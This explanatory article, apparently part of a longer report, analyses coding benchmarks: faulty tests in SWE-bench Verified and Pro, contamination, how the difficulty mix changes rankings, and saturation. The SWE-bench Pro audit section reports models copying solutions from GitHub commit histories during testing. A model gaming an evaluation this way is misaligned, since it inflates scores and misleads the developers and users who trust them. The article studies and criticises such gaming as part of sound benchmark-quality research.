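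The kind of work is at least as likely a cause. Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that need judgment. A model that scores well on these benchmarks may therefore do badly on work that needs judgment. Models with similar index scores can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Fable 5.1 an index of 164, but on software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164. Companies also sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which can raise an index score without improving the model's other work.

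Results for each task would help separate these explanations. If difficulty were the main cause, the models should do well on easy tasks of every kind and badly on harder ones. If the kind of work were the main cause, they should do well on, say, data analysis and badly on graphic design, even when the tasks are about equally hard.

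## Are the tasks that models fail hard or broken?

A model can fail a fair task because of its difficulty or the kind of work it involves, but some tasks aren't fair. A task can look hard because its tests reject correct work, its instructions leave out something the tests check, or the software environment breaks during grading. A task can also look easier than it is if its tests pass incomplete work or the model saw the solution in training.

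One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and their tests import that function by name. The name appears nowhere in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, the test file stops with an import error before any test runs, and the model fails the task.

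In one task from sympy, the algebra library, the tests cover too much. The developers had fixed three bugs in one pull request, and their tests check all three fixes, but the model sees a report of only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI described both tasks in February 2026, when it announced that it would stop reporting Verified scores. It had picked out the 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

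| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation, as in the pylint task | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out, as in the sympy task | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material fault | 40.6% | 56 |

OpenAI chose tasks to audit because a model had struggled with them, and 59.4% of those tasks were faulty. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* incorrectly gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark.

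If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading model would have had only 13 or 14 sound tasks left to solve. That could explain why the best score had risen by only six points in six months.

But models pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Suppose those 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, and that a model scoring 80.9% solved the same ones. It would then have solved about 374 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%, and failed the other 44. So a score just below the ceiling doesn't show that a model has solved nearly all the sound tasks.

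Later scores went well past 83.6%. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, responded to OpenAI's criticism in the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Press agreed that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, but said that models below that score still had room to improve. Press did not discuss the faulty tests in that comment. Fable 5 scored even higher, at 95.5%. Even if it solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 faulty ones. Either the reviewers judged some of those tasks too harshly, or the model had some way of meeting requirements it was not given.

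### Guessing and remembering

A model can sometimes guess what the tests require. For example, `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that reads annotations, and the existing code often shows how a project's developers name things or word their error messages. Guessing well is a programming skill, but not the one the task was meant to test.

A model may also remember the answer. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" (the correct version is 4.1). The model may have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the task did not include this information.

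OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each Verified task, and 15 turns to draw details of the task out of another model. All three models tested this way, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected.

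Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, counted the Verified tasks on which models showed signs of exposure. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and human experts checked whether its answers contained details it had not been given. Each model tested showed such signs on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, a model recalled parts of the actual solution or tests. The larger figure includes cases where a model named only the right file or function, which general knowledge of the project might explain.

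The same study estimated how much this familiarity raises scores. The researchers disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering and rewriting code, and rewording the issues, without changing how the programs behaved. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, the researchers also applied it to tasks created after the models' release. Scores on those did not fall, though the models needed more steps, so most of the drop on Verified probably comes from lost familiarity.

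A model can know a project well without having seen a particular task from it. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the text of an issue and asked them to name the file that needed fixing. Accuracy was 60% to 76% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% to 68% on newer issues from some of the same projects, and below 53% on issues from two other popular projects, pandas and PyTorch. The drop on newer issues suggests that models know the Verified tasks themselves, and the further drop on pandas and PyTorch suggests that they also know the projects in Verified unusually well.

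### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified, then audited it five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286:

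- AI agents investigated each task with access to its code and environment, where they could run the tests. A researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the suite.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before reading the automated analysis. This review found 249, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers found overly strict tests and missing requirements, as in Verified. They also found misleading instructions and tests too weak to catch incomplete work.

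With 30% of the tasks broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best score had reached 80.3%, so at least 10 points, or about 75 tasks, must have come from broken tasks. The number is higher if the model failed any sound tasks.

Some of those points can come from weak tests, which make a broken task easier to pass. The agent review found that weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the suite, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Without those tasks, the share of tasks on which correct work should fail drops to about 23% or 25%, and the ceiling rises to 77% or 75%. To score 80.3%, a model would still have to gain 4 or 5 points on tasks with other faults, through guessing or exposure.

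*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit posted on LessWrong the day after OpenAI first recommended the suite, examined 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task is to let users of the forum software NodeBB register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. The post also describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, in which the tests require a bug. They check whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expect the answer "false", so a model that gets the logic right fails.

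Exposure can also happen during the test if a model finds the answer online or in the project's files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. The suite's maintainers later found that a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 equal almost 16 points on the suite, more than enough to explain the 10 points above the ceiling.

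Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can correct the published scores by recalculating them on the sound tasks alone.

### What happened when the makers repaired the tasks

The maintainers answered with a new version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They sorted the faults by type:

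| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Task looks too hard |
| Tests check something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | Task looks too hard |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Task looks too hard |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Task looks too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Task looks too easy |
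| Other | 15 | 6 | |

Together these make up 66% of the suite, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures count different things. In 223 tasks, the only specific repair was to the grading files, often to make them run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Many of those tasks may have graded most patches correctly before the repair.

Faulty grading software can still fail correct work. In one flipt task, any correct patch has to update a sample settings file that the hidden tests also change. The old software could not add the tests on top of the model's edit, so it failed the patch. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, lost 44 runs to this kind of conflict. None failed this way after the software was repaired.

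Missing requirements can make an easy task look impossible. A task from vuls, a security scanner, involves listing the applications on a Mac. When the scanner can't read an application's name, the tests require it to use the folder name without its ending, so `Sample.app` becomes `Sample`. The original instructions didn't mention removing the ending, and every model setup failed. After the maintainers added that requirement, all five systems they tested solved the task, though the programming had hardly changed.

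To check each repair to the instructions, the maintainers had a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, solve the task using only the new text. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every setup on the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new suite.

That result suggests that difficulty caused very few of the leading models' remaining failures on Pro, but the repairs may also have made some tasks easier than they should be. When a task states a requirement, the model doesn't have to work it out, even if a careful developer could have inferred it from the code. The maintainers also blocked internet access during the test, which prevents models from copying solutions online but not from reproducing solutions in their training data.

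### Faults among the tasks that models pass

OpenAI's audits are weaker evidence about the rest of each suite. People reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in Verified and 286 of the 731 in Pro, starting in both cases from tasks that a model had struggled with or a filter had flagged. Tests that reject correct work are probably rarer among the other tasks, because such tests cause failures. A search that starts from failures will tend to miss weak tests, which let incorrect work pass. Weak tests were the most common fault in the random sample of 100 Pro tasks, though that audit relied heavily on Claude's reading of the tests. Researchers who retested passing patches with stronger tests also found some that should have failed.

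*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked every task in both suites for overly strict tests. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. A task's tests counted as too strict only if both models flagged them. On a set of tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

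They flagged 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro tasks. Within Verified, they flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public entries had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved. The 5% is close to their error rate on sound tasks, which supports the guess that overly strict tests are rare among tasks that models nearly always pass. The study did not look for weak tests.

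Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had Opus 5.5 loosen only the test requirements that the issue left open, then regraded 2,186 failed patches, and 61% passed. Looser tests also let more wrong patches through, so 61% is an upper limit on how many of the failed patches were correct. For comparison, they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. The gap suggests that many of the patches in the first group were correct. When the model was allowed to decline, it left all of the unflagged tests alone.

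Other suites built from GitHub have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of them, or 48%, reject correct patches. To reach each verdict, the researchers had to produce an alternative fix and show that it failed the tests. *TestJack* (2026) found missing or ambiguous requirements in the instructions for 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding suite.

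### What broken tasks do to difficulty labels

When researchers estimate difficulty from models' results, a task that no model passes counts as the hardest in its suite, even if it is broken. The same method makes a difficult task look easy if models have memorised it.

Time estimates from developers don't depend on models' results, so a broken test can't change a task's label. It can still change how hard a whole difficulty band appears to be for models. Aggarwal and Hu compared flagged and unflagged Verified tasks in each band, using the average pass rate of the 30 best public entries:

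| Estimated time | Tasks flagged | Pass rate, flagged tasks | Pass rate, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

More than half of the long tasks have tests that appear too strict. One likely reason is that larger changes involve more choices that the issue doesn't specify, and the tests may accept only the ones the developers made.

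Across all tasks, flagged or not, models pass 86% of those in the shortest band and 38% of those in the longest, a gap of 48 points. Among the unflagged tasks, the gap is only 25 points, so overly strict tests could account for nearly half of the apparent difference between short and long tasks. Longer tasks still seem to be harder for models, which fail 7% of the unflagged short tasks and 32% of the unflagged long ones. Some flagged tasks may be hard as well as unfair, in which case leaving them out makes the long tasks look easier than they are.

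Results alone don't show whether a task is hard or broken, so someone has to look at how the models failed. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for benchmark builders, recommends checking whether failed attempts went wrong at the step meant to be difficult. A task may be broken if many attempts arrive at the same "wrong" answer, which may reflect a reasonable reading of the instructions, or if a small hint changes the pass rate sharply, as it did in the vuls task.

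## Can the mix of easy and hard tasks change which model comes out ahead?

Models A and B, the two imaginary models that tied at 80%, took a suite of 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Model A passes 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, while Model B passes 90% and 40%. If those pass rates stay the same and only the mix changes, the two models no longer tie:

| Easy tasks in the suite | Model A | Model B |
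|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 65% |

If Model A leads by 5 points on easy tasks and Model B leads by 20 points on hard ones, B's overall lead in points is 20 × (1 − p) − 5 × p, where p is the share of easy tasks. The models tie when p is 0.8. Model A scores higher overall if more than 80% of the tasks are easy, and Model B scores higher if less than 80% are.

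The order can change only because one model is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones. If A did better on both, it would score higher on every mix. But if the two models were tested on different suites, A could be better at both kinds of task and still score lower, if its suite had many more hard tasks than B's.

### Reversals in published results

Vals AI (2026), a company that tests AI models, published SWE-bench Verified results for 88 combinations of model and harness, with a pass rate for each time band. Two models with similar scores had very different results on the long tasks:

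| | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | Over 1 hour (45 tasks) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling Small | 94% | 80% | 42% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 77% | 76% | 79.6% |

Inkling Small finished 13 tasks ahead of Sonnet 5. It solved 28 more of the tasks under an hour, while Sonnet 5 solved 15 more of the longer ones, which make up 9% of the suite. If the pass rates in each group stayed the same, the models would tie on a suite with about 16% long tasks, and Sonnet 5 would lead on any suite with a larger share. Long tasks made up 22% of OpenAI's sample of the original SWE-bench, and on that mix Sonnet 5 would win by about 78% to 75%.

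A difference of 15 tasks out of 45 is hard to explain by chance, although searching 88 sets of results for a reversal will turn up some that are due to luck. The long band also has the most tests that appear too strict, so part of Sonnet 5's lead there may come from guessing or remembering what the tests require.

The order at the top of the same leaderboard is less secure. Claude Opus 5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 97.0% to 96.4%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 long tasks and Opus 5 missed four. With the original SWE-bench mix, DeepSeek V4 Pro would lead by about half a point. A difference of four tasks is weak evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro is better at long tasks, but Opus 5's overall lead is only three tasks.

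*GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building parts of video games, and its two versions rank the leading models differently. The core version has 154 tasks, and the full version adds 179 variants that require more understanding of images and animation. When both models were given screenshots and video, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3 Pro by 56.5% to 54.5% on the core version but trailed by 52.0% to 53.8% on the full one.

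Annotators labelled 131 of the 333 tasks easy and 202 hard, according to how much visual understanding each task required. GPT-5.4 led by 8.4 points on the easy tasks and Gemini 3 Pro by 8.5 on the hard ones, so which model leads overall depends on which group is larger. The two-point leads could be chance. But the models also swapped places without the visual aids, and Gemini 3 Pro then led by nine points on the full version.

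Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the hard ones evidently weren't harder for it. The reversal probably depends more on how much visual work the suite contains than on difficulty in general.

A model can also lead on easy tasks but need a large change in the mix to come out ahead overall. *AIDABench* (2026) rates the difficulty of data-analysis tasks by the number of key steps an expert would take. Given three attempts at each task, Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 87.0% to 84.3% on easy tasks, but lost by 3 points on medium ones and 4 on hard ones. Easy tasks make up 29.5% of the suite, and that share would have to exceed about 55% for Gemini 3 Pro to win overall, if the ratio of medium to hard tasks stayed the same.

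Across a whole leaderboard, changing how questions are weighted moves most models only a little. *RankLLM* (2026) ranked 30 models by a method that accounts for each question's difficulty, and compared the result with a ranking by plain accuracy. Six models kept their places and none moved more than four. The models in 21st, 26th and 28th place were among those that moved most, while the model in second place moved by one. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) changed the weights for another reason, to account for prompts on which models tend to succeed or fail together. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and ranks by up to five places among 14 models.

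### What would the right mix be?

The right mix of easy and hard tasks depends on what the score is for. A team that wants an agent to clear a backlog of small bugs needs a suite that resembles the backlog, and might do best with Model A. If it instead wants to hand over day-long projects, it needs mostly long tasks and would probably prefer Model B. Choosing equal numbers of easy and hard tasks is also a judgment that the two matter equally.

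*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the mix of easy and hard tasks also affects how progress looks over time. If a designer puts many tasks in one part of the difficulty range, a model that improves in that part gains more points than one that improves elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues make a suite's purpose measurable by defining a *target distribution*, the spread of difficulty in the work that the score is supposed to represent. A model's target score is its average pass rate over that distribution. They then measure how far the suite's spread of difficulty is from the target distribution and calculate how much this gap could distort a comparison between two models.

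Each task has a position on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The *mismatch* is the smallest average distance per task that the tasks would have to move along this scale for their spread to match the target. Mathematicians call this the 1-Wasserstein distance.

If the target is an even spread, the calculation is short. Sort the n tasks from easiest to hardest, and compare the difficulty zᵢ of each one with the evenly spaced position uᵢ = (i − ½)/n:

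mismatch = (1/n) × [|z₁ − u₁| + |z₂ − u₂| + … + |zₙ − uₙ|]

For example, suppose four tasks have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Evenly spaced tasks would have difficulties of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the differences are 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125. The mismatch is the average of these differences, about 0.24.

### How far can a mismatch distort a comparison?

A mismatch does no harm if the gap between two models is the same at every difficulty. If one model leads by 5 points on easy, medium and hard tasks alike, it leads by 5 points on any mix. The distortion can be large only if the gap changes quickly as tasks get harder. Sun and colleagues prove that

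|gap on the suite − gap on the target| ≤ L × mismatch

where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes along the scale. Suppose that B's lead over A rises steadily from −5 points on the easiest task to 20 on the hardest, so L is 25 points. On a suite with a mismatch of 0.148, the gap could be wrong by at most 25 × 0.148, or 3.7 points.

This means that a model leading by more than L × mismatch on either the target or the suite must also lead on the other. In the example, a 4-point lead on the suite could not become a deficit on the target, but a 2-point lead could.

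The condition is hard to use in practice. Finding L requires each model's pass rate at every difficulty, and anyone who has those can calculate the target scores directly. The formula also leaves out chance. Sun and colleagues add a second term for it:

√(2 × ln(2/δ) / (n × k))

Here n is the number of tasks, k is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the risk of error that the reader accepts. For a 5% risk, the term is 12 points for 500 tasks attempted once each and 38 points for 50 tasks. This limit is cautious, and typical errors are smaller. But leading models often differ by only a point or two, so the guarantee will rarely apply to them.

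### The figures for four coding suites

Sun and colleagues calculated the mismatch for 25 benchmarks, using an even spread as the target and difficulties fitted from models' results. Four of the benchmarks involve programming:

| Suite | Tasks | Mismatch | Largest gap between neighbouring tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| MBPP+ (short Python exercises) | 378 | 0.163 | 0.049 |
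| USACO (programming olympiad problems) | 307 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks have a mismatch of 0.10 or more, which Sun and colleagues treat as comparatively large. Uncertainty in the difficulty estimates typically adds an error of about 0.011, so HumanEval and MBPP+ are too close to rank against each other, but both are clearly further from an even spread than the other two.

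The mismatch score measures how far off a suite's mix of difficulties is, but not in which direction. HumanEval's mismatch of 0.148 could come from too many easy tasks, too many hard ones or too many of medium difficulty, so a reader would need to see the task difficulties to know which models the suite favours.

The lowest figure in the table, 0.053, comes from a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, and sources disagree about how those tasks were chosen. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied the results, calls them a random subset on its page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini*, the documentation for a testing tool, says they were carefully selected and have the same spread of difficulty as the full suite. If they were chosen at random, they could differ noticeably from the other 450 tasks, so the 0.053 may not apply to Verified as a whole.

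Small suites also give unstable scores. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same harness scored 54% and 68% on these 50 tasks. An even spread of difficulty doesn't help much if a model's score can change by 14 points between runs.

### Is an even spread a good standard?

Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread of task difficulty only when nobody has a better target. They consider two models that differ by a known average amount over the whole difficulty scale, when nobody knows where on the scale the difference lies. If a target puts extra weight on easy tasks and the difference lies among the hard ones, the target score understates it. They prove that only an even spread preserves the full average difference wherever it lies.

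The proof is correct, but it assumes much of its conclusion. The "average difference" that a target must preserve gives equal weight to every part of the scale, so an even spread of tasks preserves it. The meaning of equal weight depends on the scale. Suppose a suite's tasks take people between 1 minute and 16 hours. If the designer spaces them evenly in minutes, half take more than 8 hours. If the designer spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale, like the one in METR's charts, half take less than about 31 minutes. Both suites are evenly spaced, but they could rank two models differently.

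There is some evidence, from maths rather than coding, that a more even mix of difficulties gives better rankings. Sun and colleagues removed questions from each of eight maths benchmarks to make its mix of difficulties more even. They ranked 12 models on each reduced benchmark and compared the order with the models' average results on the other seven. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing the same number of questions at random gave 0.895.

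One benchmark, Minerva-Math, accounts for more than half of that improvement, rising from 0.601 to 0.790. Three of the eight benchmarks didn't improve. The comparison also shows only better agreement with other maths tests, and those tests may not match anyone's actual work.

Another problem is that Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with the one-parameter model, which gives the model with the higher ability a better chance on every task. Under that formula, changing the mix of tasks can widen or narrow the gap between two models but can't change which one is ahead. Reversals happen only where real results depart from the formula, for example because a model that is strong on hard tasks makes careless mistakes on easy ones. The mismatch figures therefore can't show how often reversals occur. Results for each difficulty band, like those from Vals AI, are better evidence.

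### Evenly spread and easy throughout

Sun and colleagues rescale each suite's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, so a suite can have a mismatch of almost zero even if all its tasks are easy. Suppose the fitted difficulties are evenly spaced from −4 to −2. A model with an ability of 3 would pass 99.3% of the hardest tasks and 99.9% of the easiest. The suite would look ideal by this measure but be almost useless for comparing strong models.

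SWE-bench Verified Mini is close to a real case. Developers estimated that 91% of the tasks in the full suite take less than an hour, yet the subset has the most even spread of difficulty of the four. The spread is even for the models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which score between 0% and 72% on the subset. The leaderboard's newest entries date from October 2025. For a model like Opus 5, which passes 97% of the full suite, nearly all of the tasks are easy.

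Rescaling also gives the most extreme tasks a lot of influence. If 99 tasks are evenly spaced between difficulties 0 and 2, adding one task at 4 stretches the scale and squeezes the other 99 into its lower half. The mismatch then rises from almost zero to 0.24, which is higher than for any of the 25 benchmarks. A single task with a faulty test can therefore change the measurement for the whole suite.

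### Progress that falls into a gap

The last column of the table shows a different weakness. HumanEval has no tasks in a stretch covering 16.5% of its difficulty scale. If a new version of a model improved only on tasks of that difficulty, its HumanEval score wouldn't change.

Sun and colleagues prove that the largest gap in difficulty between tasks determines which improvements a benchmark is guaranteed to detect. An improvement that covers a range of difficulty no wider than this gap may fall entirely inside it, and then no statistical test can detect it, however often the model repeats the suite. A wider range must contain at least one task, so enough repeated attempts will eventually reveal the improvement. Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a largest gap of 0.10 or more.

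That is a worst case, and it requires an improvement that stops abruptly at both edges of the gap. A model that gets better at medium tasks will usually also do somewhat better on slightly easier and slightly harder ones. Coverage gaps probably matter most to developers who train a model on a narrow range of tasks and want to see whether the training worked.

To fill gaps, Sun and colleagues developed BenchFill, which rewrites existing questions. It aims for the middle of a gap and works in rounds:

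1. It picks the four available questions whose difficulty is closest to the target.
2. A language model rewrites each of them into four new versions, with nearby questions and their difficulties as a guide.
3. Another language model checks the answers and discards faulty versions.
4. The models that supplied the original difficulties attempt the rest, which places each new question on the same scale.
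5. The new questions join the pool for the next round. After at most eight rounds, BenchFill proposes the closest match, and at least three human experts check it.

One original question was to find the expected number of regions in a disk divided by two perpendicular diameters and 25 random chords. BenchFill's version has one diameter and eight chords. Its difficulty is 0.674, close to the target of 0.671 and below the original's 0.750.

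Sun and colleagues tested BenchFill on eight benchmarks, five in maths and one each in logic, biology and instruction following. Adding three new questions to each benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed questions would have reduced it by 35%.

None of the eight covers coding, where rewriting is likely to be harder. A new maths question needs a correct answer, but a new SWE-bench task needs a working codebase, a clear issue, and tests that accept every correct fix. Faults in those tests are common even when people write them.

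Sun and colleagues also tested whether filling a gap helps to detect progress. They trained three models to improve in the region of a gap, each on a different 30-question maths contest. None of the original contests showed a statistically detectable gain, but all three did after BenchFill added one question to each.

Nearly all of the measured gain came from the added question. In one contest, the average rose by 0.2 points without it and 3.4 points with it, so the model went from never solving the new question to always solving it. The experiment confirms that adding a question of the right difficulty can reveal training aimed at that difficulty. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary improvements, which are seldom so narrow.

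### Separating a change of mix from a change in pass rates

When a model scores higher on one suite than on another, the difference can come from an easier mix, from higher pass rates within the difficulty bands, or from both. Anyone with results for each band can separate the two. In this example the shares are those of the original SWE-bench sample and of SWE-bench Verified, and the pass rates are invented:

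| Estimated time | Share of SWE-bench | Share of Verified | Pass rate on SWE-bench | Pass rate on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 39.2% | 28% | 48% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 51.8% | 15% | 26% |
| Over 1 hour | 22.2% | 9.0% | 5% | 8% |
| Whole suite | | | 16.0% | 33.0% |

Keeping the old pass rates and applying the new mix gives a score of 19.2%, so the mix explains 3.2 of the 17 points and higher pass rates explain the other 13.8. This split depends on which change is made first. Changing the pass rates first gives 27.4%, which leaves 5.6 points for the mix. Statisticians often average the two results, which here gives 4.4 points for the mix and 12.6 for the pass rates.

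OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in 2024, when it found higher pass rates within Verified's time bands. The comparison also covered SWE-bench Lite, a cheaper 300-task version. The best agent at the time scored 43% on Lite, while the best on the full suite scored 20%.

Lite and Verified were easier than SWE-bench for different reasons. Pass rates within each time band were about the same on Lite as on SWE-bench, so Lite's higher scores came mainly from its larger share of short tasks.

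Lite's selection rules are consistent with this result. According to SWE-bench's description of the subset, they exclude any fix that edits more than one file, makes changes in more than three places, or creates or removes a file. By OpenAI's labels, fewer than 10% of Lite's tasks would take over an hour, compared with 22% in the original sample. This contradicts the description's claim that Lite preserves the original's spread of difficulty.

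Lite also supports OpenAI's explanation that pass rates rose on Verified because faulty tasks were removed. Time bands are broad, so OpenAI's quality screen could also have raised pass rates by removing the harder tasks within each band, even if none of them were faulty. But Lite's rules removed the larger fixes, and pass rates within its bands hardly changed. Choosing smaller fixes apparently does little to raise pass rates, so the removal of faulty tasks is the likelier explanation.

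## What can be done when the best models solve most of the tasks?

A suite is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, and this can happen while many tasks are still unsolved. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines the top ten agents on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. In September 2024, the ten scores spanned 19.2 points and fell into three *tiers*, groups of agents whose results are statistically indistinguishable. In September 2026, they spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier.

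The top ten agents still had tasks left to solve in April 2026, when each solved between 76% and 80% of the suite. Together, the current ten have solved 91% of it, counting every task solved by at least one of them. Companies report scores above 95% for newer models, but the ranking at the top had become unreliable long before that. The official top ten have formed no more than two tiers since March 2025.

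### How to tell a lead from luck

Suppose that one agent solves 395 of the 500 tasks and another solves 388, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. The tasks that both solve, or both fail, don't help show which is better. If the two agents have different results on 81 tasks, the first must have solved 44 of those and the second 37. A fair coin tossed 81 times would give a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the lead is very weak evidence that the first agent is better.

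Ten agents make 45 pairs. If a researcher tested each pair separately and accepted a 5% risk of error each time, about two pairs would seem to differ even if all ten agents were equally good. Dong and colleagues therefore test the pairs together. They shuffle the agents' results within each task many times, which shows how large the gaps between equally good agents can get by chance. Then they go down the ranking from the top and start a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. This keeps the risk of any false split at about 5%.

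On SWE-bench Verified, two models' scores must differ by about 6.3 points, or 32 tasks, for the statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Neighbouring models in the top ten differ by at most 1.4 points. Detecting a gap that small would take roughly 20 times as many tasks, or about 10,000, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of tasks.

Agents in the same tier may not be equally good, since the test can miss a difference of several points. The number of tiers is also uncertain. When Dong and colleagues redrew the tasks at random, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time.

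### Would stronger tests restore the ranking?

Some of the patches that pass are wrong, so better tests might reveal differences between the agents. Dong and colleagues used results from researchers who rechecked the passing patches of the top 30 agents with stronger tests. These tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and between 10.8% and 23.2% for the others. At the median rate, an agent that solved 395 tasks would lose about 70.

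The stronger tests narrowed the top tier from 23 of the 30 agents to five, but the 18 agents that dropped out were still almost impossible to tell apart from each other.

The correction didn't produce a reliable order within the groups. Eight of the 18 pairs of neighbours whose scores had differed swapped places. But deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. Dong and colleagues treat the stronger tests as correct, but a stricter test can also reject a good patch.

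### Building a harder suite

The usual response to saturation is to build a harder suite, but it may not stay hard for long. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Copied solutions and broken tasks account for some of this rise, so it overstates how much the models improved. Even so, Claude Opus 5 solves nearly all of the repaired version of the suite.

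Scores have also risen on Terminal-Bench-Science, a suite of 70 tasks based on scientists' own work. The best agent solved 30.0% of the tasks when Terminal-Bench released the suite in August 2026, and by October the top score on the leaderboard was 68.1%.

A harder suite can separate models that an easier one leaves close together. In Terminal-Bench's comparison of versions 2.1 and 3.0, Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Most of the extra separation was between Fable 5 and the other five models, whose scores spanned 4.7 points on version 2.1 and 6.8 on version 3.0. GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score on version 3.0, only 0.6 points above Fable 5.

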